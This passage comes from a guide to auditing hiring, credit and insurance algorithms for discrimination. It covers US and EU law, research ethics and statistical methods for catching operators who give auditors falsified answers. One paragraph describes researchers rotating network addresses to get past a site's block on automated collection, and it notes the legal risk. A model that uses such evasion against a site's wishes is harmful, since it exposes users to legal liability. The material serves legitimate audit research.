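- It did not decide whether using false or borrowed business credentials would break the law. Wilson had once used a real business's details to get into a recruitment site, but the researchers ruled this out for their new study.
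- As the law firm ZwillGen (2020) notes, the decision doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

Later developments have mostly favoured testers. According to the law firm Proskauer's summary of *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that people exceed authorised access when they enter a computer lawfully but take information from areas that are off limits to them. Lawyers call this the "gates-up-or-down" test. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes it as still uncertain whether terms of service or a warning letter can count as a closed gate, although its author expects courts to interpret the idea narrowly.

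In a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers California, strongly indicated that collecting data from public web pages doesn't violate the Act, even if the site forbids it. The law firm Troutman points out that the court did not address other possible claims. When the Justice Department revised its prosecution policy in May 2022, it announced that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites would not by itself justify federal charges. The policy is weaker protection than a law, because the department can change it and companies can still sue.

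The latest major ruling concerns AI agents, which a tester could use to fill in forms. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered the user, not Perplexity, to be the one accessing Amazon's computers, partly because the agent worked through the user's own browser. This helps companies that make such tools more than it helps testers, because a tester who sends an agent to a website is the user and remains responsible for the access.

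The ruling is also preliminary, and the case continues. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and that website owners may have claims under contract, copyright or tort law. A tester should therefore read the terms before starting and keep a copy, since the site may change them.

During the 2024 Italian audit, the comparison site blocked automated collection even though the researchers were rotating their network addresses. They finished by hand and tested fewer values than they had planned. Rotating addresses can also add noise to the prices, because it changes the location the site detects. In the United States, continuing after a block or a warning letter would be legally riskier than entering an invented driver. Other countries have their own computer-misuse laws, and the Eticas Foundation recommends checking the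 local law and the site's terms before designing the audit.

### Costs to other people

Audit studies break some ordinary rules of research ethics. Sandvig and colleagues acknowledge that such studies waste innocent people's time and that researchers can't ask for their consent, because people who know about a test may behave differently. Many published studies don't mention telling the participants afterwards. Researchers have generally accepted this because evidence of discrimination is so valuable, but that justifies a study only if its question is important and the harm is limited. In 2001 a Columbia business professor sent New York restaurants invented letters claiming that their food had poisoned him, and two dozen restaurant owners sued.

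Testing a program wastes less human time than testing a landlord, but people often handle the submissions too. A recruiter may read an invented application and phone the candidate, or shortlist the invented candidate in place of a real applicant. Invented contact details can belong to a stranger, who then gets the sales calls. Testers should use email addresses and phone numbers they control, withdraw applications quickly, and stop before buying an insurance policy or accepting an interview.

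Privacy International avoided most of these problems by acting as both employer and applicant. No outside recruiter had to read the CVs, and no real candidate was competing for the jobs. The same arrangement would work for an attribute test, with invented CVs instead of the staff members' own. It is a good way to test the scoring, though it can't measure how real employers use the scores.

Wilson and Mislove planned to post fictitious jobs where real people might see them, so they promised to state in every posting and profile that it was not real. This warning protects job seekers, but it may also affect the classifier's output. Including the same warning in both profiles of a pair keeps the comparison fair, unless the system gives every profile with the warning the same low score. The tester can check for this by submitting a few profiles with and without the warning to a private listing.

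Sending many requests can also slow a website down for other users. Fabris and colleagues therefore sent fewer than 200 a day, which spread their audit over 17 days. A slower test gives the operator more time to change the system midway, so the identical pairs matter more.

A tester could also harm a company by publishing a false accusation. Sandvig and colleagues note that housing audits in the 1970s estimated discrimination across many landlords, so the result for any one landlord was unimportant, whereas an audit of an algorithm usually targets one platform. A tester who plans to name a company should first repeat the tests that showed the largest differences, then ask the company to explain them. Talenteria told Privacy International about its monthly updates and a new feature that lets recruiters override scores, but Manatal did not respond.

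## Audits carried out with the operator's knowledge

An operator that cooperates with an audit can remove most of the obstacles that outsiders face:

| What the operator provides | What the tester can then do |
|---|---|
| Field definitions and the rules that link fields | Change linked fields together without guessing which ones depend on each other |
| Real records | Flip attributes in profiles that occur in practice, in realistic proportions |
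| Scores as well as decisions | Measure shifts too small to carry anyone across the threshold |
| A frozen version of the model | Rule out updates in the middle of the test |
| High query limits | Repeat submissions and test combinations of attributes |

An internal team can usually get all five, often before release, but it works for the company whose product it is testing. A contracted auditor gets whatever the contract allows. A regulator is more independent and may be able to compel access, but it has to know what to ask for. Results from the frozen version may not apply to the live service, so a tester should run part of the test there too.

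Real records matter because an audit's result can depend on the population they come from. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues trained a model on Californian census records to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. In California, the model's rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by about one percentage point. Estimates of this gap using records from elsewhere in the United States were off by an average of about 13 points. With records from any of six states, including Nebraska and Utah, an auditor who tolerated a gap of up to 20 points would have wrongly failed the model. A flip rate depends on the population in the same way, as in the toy lender example.

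### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, and life and health insurance. Car insurance, the subject of the Italian audits, is not on the list. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the market before that date is exempt unless its provider substantially modifies it, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

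Once the rules apply, providers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act does not require an attribute flip or any other specific test, and providers of hiring or credit systems will assess their own compliance. The authorities that enforce the Act can demand a high-risk system's documentation and its training and test data. Equality bodies can request documents through those authorities, and can ask the authorities to organise a technical test if the documents are not enough.

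The Omnibus also widened an exception in data protection law. Providers and users of any AI system may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards and may not let other parties access it, which could make it hard to share with an outside auditor. An attribute flip does not require anyone's real ethnic origin, because the tester fills in that field, so an operator will often have to consider this kind of test before using sensitive data. Measuring the gap between real groups still requires the sensitive data.

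The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks such as discrimination and pay for an independent audit every year. Approved researchers can also request data from them. When an AI system is part of such a platform, supervision under the AI Act also starts from these assessments and audits. The Omnibus assigns this supervision to the European Commission's AI Office.

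People with a right to data do not always receive it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions Social Science One, a research partnership whose promised data from Facebook was repeatedly delayed. It also cites the European Commission's €120 million fine against X in 2025 as a case where the data never arrived.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools within the year before an employer uses them, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates ratios like those used for the four-fifths rule, based on selection rates or rates of above-average scores, for sex, race and combinations of the two. These ratios measure gaps between groups, so they can look good even when the tool deducts points from every woman's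 score, if the women who apply are better qualified.

### Comparing the audit interface with ordinary use

The weakness of an announced audit is that the operator controls the interface and could answer the auditor's queries differently from real ones. Differences can also arise by accident. Researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official research interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections, and scientists working with Meta's data found it inconsistent. Checking the audit interface is therefore worthwhile even if nobody suspects the operator of cheating.

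Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues show in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who uses only the audit interface cannot detect whether the system answers auditors differently from ordinary users, however many queries they send. Their method adds a smaller number of answers from a second source that the operator does not tailor to the auditor, such as the public website. If both sources take the same inputs and the system is consistent, a single mismatch proves that the sources differ.

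Often the inputs are not the same. The audit interface might have a field for gender, while the public form accepts only a résumé. The auditor then has to translate between them, for example by guessing gender from first names, and wrong guesses cause some mismatches even if the operator is honest. Let $p$ be the accuracy of the translation. With an honest operator, a share $1-p$ of the comparisons will not match. If the operator falsifies a share $\gamma$ of the answers, the expected share of mismatches rises to

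$$\gamma p + (1-\gamma)(1-p)$$

The researchers' rule for French first names, which uses only the last letter, is right 94.2% of the time. In 127 comparisons, an honest operator would produce about seven mismatches on average and more than 12 only about 3% of the time, so an auditor who finds 20 has good reason to question the operator.

The method assumes that the operator does not recognise the auditor on the public site. Realistic profiles make recognition less likely. The auditor must also estimate $p$ from independent sources, such as a census, because the researchers prove that the check is worthless if the operator can influence this estimate. When both assumptions hold, a formula gives the number of comparisons the auditor needs to detect a given amount of falsification with a chosen probability.

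In a simulation with census data, the approval rate for women was 24% of the rate for men, and falsifying 32% of the relevant answers was enough to pass the four-fifths rule. The method detected the falsification 70% of the time when 127 of 750 queries were set aside for comparisons, and 100% of the time with about 340. Under the formula above, 127 comparisons should detect a 32% rate almost every time. The difference may be because the simulation falsified answers for only some of the applicants. An auditor should treat the formula as optimistic and make more comparisons than it suggests.

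Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measure fairness as a ratio of approval rates, so their published results cover group gaps, not attribute flips. But the comparison between interfaces uses individual answers, so an auditor could submit the same original profile and flipped copy through both and check whether the flip has the same effect in each. If both forms have the same questions, the auditor doesn't need to translate the profiles and only has to account for the noise floor.

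### Comparing answers with known cases

Even when a system has no public interface, such as a score that only a bank's staff see, an auditor may know the correct answers for some cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post that a moderation system clearly ought to allow. The auditor collects a set of such cases, submits them to the audit interface and counts the wrong answers. If the count exceeds a limit, the auditor suspects that the answers do not come from the real model.

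This assumes the real model is accurate enough to stay within the limit. The auditor must also keep the cases private. The researchers prove that an operator who knows exactly what the auditor expects can always find answers that appear both fair and honest.

The guarantee is a probability of detection, which the auditor can calculate in advance by assuming that all models within the error limit are equally likely. It depends on the ratio of the distance between the auditor's correct answers and the nearest set of answers with no gap between groups to the error limit. If the correct answers contain no gap, the probability is zero, because the auditor already expected answers without one. If the distance is as large as the error limit, detection is certain.

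The experiments used census records from Minnesota, with models that predicted employment, and photographs of celebrities, with models that predicted features such as a smile. An operator could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the number of queries to 5,000, the gap an operator could hide shrank to zero for smiles, which models recognise reliably. Some of it remained in the other three settings.

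More queries do not always help. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 cases, half from each group, and tolerates errors in 20% of them. If the real model is wrong in 15%, 50 more answers can be wrong without exceeding the limit. If all 50 are in one group of 500, they can change that group's approval rate by 10 percentage points. With 10,000 cases, the limit would allow 500 more wrong answers in a group of 5,000, which is still 10 points.

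The researchers set the limit at the error rate of the most accurate model they could train, which leaves less room for deception. But an honest operator with a mediocre model would fail the check, so an auditor should treat a failure as a reason to investigate, not as proof of deception.

The method covers only the difference between two groups' rates of positive answers. It would be hard to extend to attribute flips, because an edited profile has no known correct answer. If a tester changes a borrower's nationality, nobody knows whether that invented person would have repaid the loan.

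### Concealing which answers the auditor reads

The protocol by Godinot and colleagues, published in August 2026, hides the auditor's choice of cases from the operator:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of candidate profiles.
2. The operator runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, which prevents later changes.
3. The auditor draws a random sample and reads only those answers. A technique called private information retrieval keeps the operator from learning which ones.
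4. The auditor calculates the gap between groups and compares a few answers with ones obtained independently. These control cases are called canaries.

If the operator has falsified a share $s$ of its answers, and each of $k$ canaries has a probability $u$ of going unrecognised, the chance that at least one canary exposes the falsification is

$$1 - (1 - us)^k$$

The protocol assumes that a regulator can impose it, that the candidates resemble the people the system handles, and that the auditor has true answers for the canaries. The cryptography guarantees that the operator cannot tell which answers the auditor reads. An operator that wanted to be confident of passing would therefore have to falsify answers throughout the candidate set, which would make a canary more likely to expose the falsification.

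Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for an operator that needs to hide half of its gap. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, with race as the attribute, an auditor with 50 canaries would catch such an operator 67.9% of the time in an ordinary audit and 90.0% under the protocol. The sample contained 1,389 people in both cases, and the candidate set contained 2,778. The method did much worse on a dataset of social media posts in which the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, raising the chance of detection from 1.5% to 2.8%. Secrecy adds little computing time, since each retrieval from a 128-megabyte database takes about 28 milliseconds.

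The 90.0% detection rate depends on how cautious the operator is. In an ordinary audit, the operator would have to falsify 39 answers, or 2.8% of the sample. Under the protocol, the researchers assume that the operator removes the entire gap from the candidate set, which takes 156 false answers, or 5.6% of the set. An operator that removed only half the gap would falsify about 2.8%, and the canaries would catch it about 68% of the time, as in an ordinary audit. But the gap in the candidate set would be right at the limit, so a random sample would exceed the limit about half the time. The chance of escaping both checks would fall from about 32% to about 16%, so the protocol would still help, but less than the 90.0% suggests.

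These results, too, concern gaps between groups. Godinot and colleagues say the analysis extends to any measure for which an auditor can limit the effect of a single answer. A flip rate should qualify, since one answer affects only one of $n$ pairs, but they have not worked out this case. The candidate set would have to include both halves of every pair, so the operator could easily recognise the type of test but could not tell which pairs the auditor reads.

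### Released data in place of queries

In *P2NIA*, the auditor tells the operator how many records to provide and which groups to compare, instead of querying the model. The operator runs the model on its own records and releases a privacy-protected version of the results. Each released record includes a person's group, the model's prediction and the real outcome, so the auditor can calculate differences in approval or error rates between groups.

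The protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what the operator releases. Adding or removing a person may change the probability of any particular release by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The operator can achieve this by adding random errors to the records or by training a generator of synthetic records on noisy statistics. In the version with random errors, a yes-or-no field keeps its true value with probability

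$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

which is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$. If the model approved 40% of people, about 45% would appear as approved in the released data. The auditor knows the error rate and can work back to 40%.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested three versions on two sets of US census records. The two synthetic data generators estimated the gaps between men and women much more accurately than an auditor who sent queries, and the version with random errors did about as well or better. But the auditor they compared against chose every field's value at random, which produces many profiles of people who could not exist. An auditor with good public statistics would probably do better. The main results use $\varepsilon = 10$, which allows a factor of about 22,000. At that setting, a yes-or-no field keeps its true value more than 99.99% of the time, so the version with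 random errors barely alters the records. With stronger privacy, the estimates became less accurate.

This arrangement spares the operator from maintaining a query interface, but the auditor has to trust that the operator used the deployed model, included a fair selection of its records, left the predictions unchanged and applied the privacy method as described. The generators also preserve only some relationships, mainly those between group, prediction and outcome, so answers about smaller groups, such as older women, may be unreliable.

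An auditor cannot detect direct reliance from the released data, because each record has a prediction for only one value of the attribute. An operator could score every record twice, once with each value, and include both predictions in the release. The auditor could then estimate a flip rate, but would still have to trust the operator to have scored the records honestly.

### What an audit report should contain

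Another auditor should be able to repeat the test from the report and its files alone. The report should state:

- the system, its version, the dates of the test, the interface and the decision threshold;
- who paid for the audit, what access the operator gave, and whether the operator saw the profiles or the results in advance;
- where the base profiles came from and how the auditor weighted them, with the files themselves or the code and random seed that produced them;
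- every field that changed in each flip, the rules for linked fields, and the number of profiles that the auditor discarded or could not flip;
- the number and order of submissions, the errors, and the noise floor for both originals and flipped copies;
- the formula for each measure, with confidence intervals and with gains and losses listed separately;
- every attribute tested, including those that had no detectable effect;
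- any comparison between the audit interface and ordinary use, with the number of mismatches.

An audit report needs more detail than "the flip rate was 4.2%". It might say, "In 1,000 pairs submitted to version 3.1 between 2 and 6 March, changing 'citizen' to 'non-citizen' turned 30 approvals into refusals and 12 refusals into approvals. Of 500 identical pairs, four received different decisions." A second auditor can compare new results with each of these figures and see where they differ.

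If the profiles contain personal data, the auditor can publish a synthetic version with the scripts, as the journalists in Rotterdam did, and state who holds the originals. Publishing every profile would let the operator know them before the next audit. To avoid this, the auditor can publish the used profiles and the method for making them, then use that method to generate a new private set for each audit.
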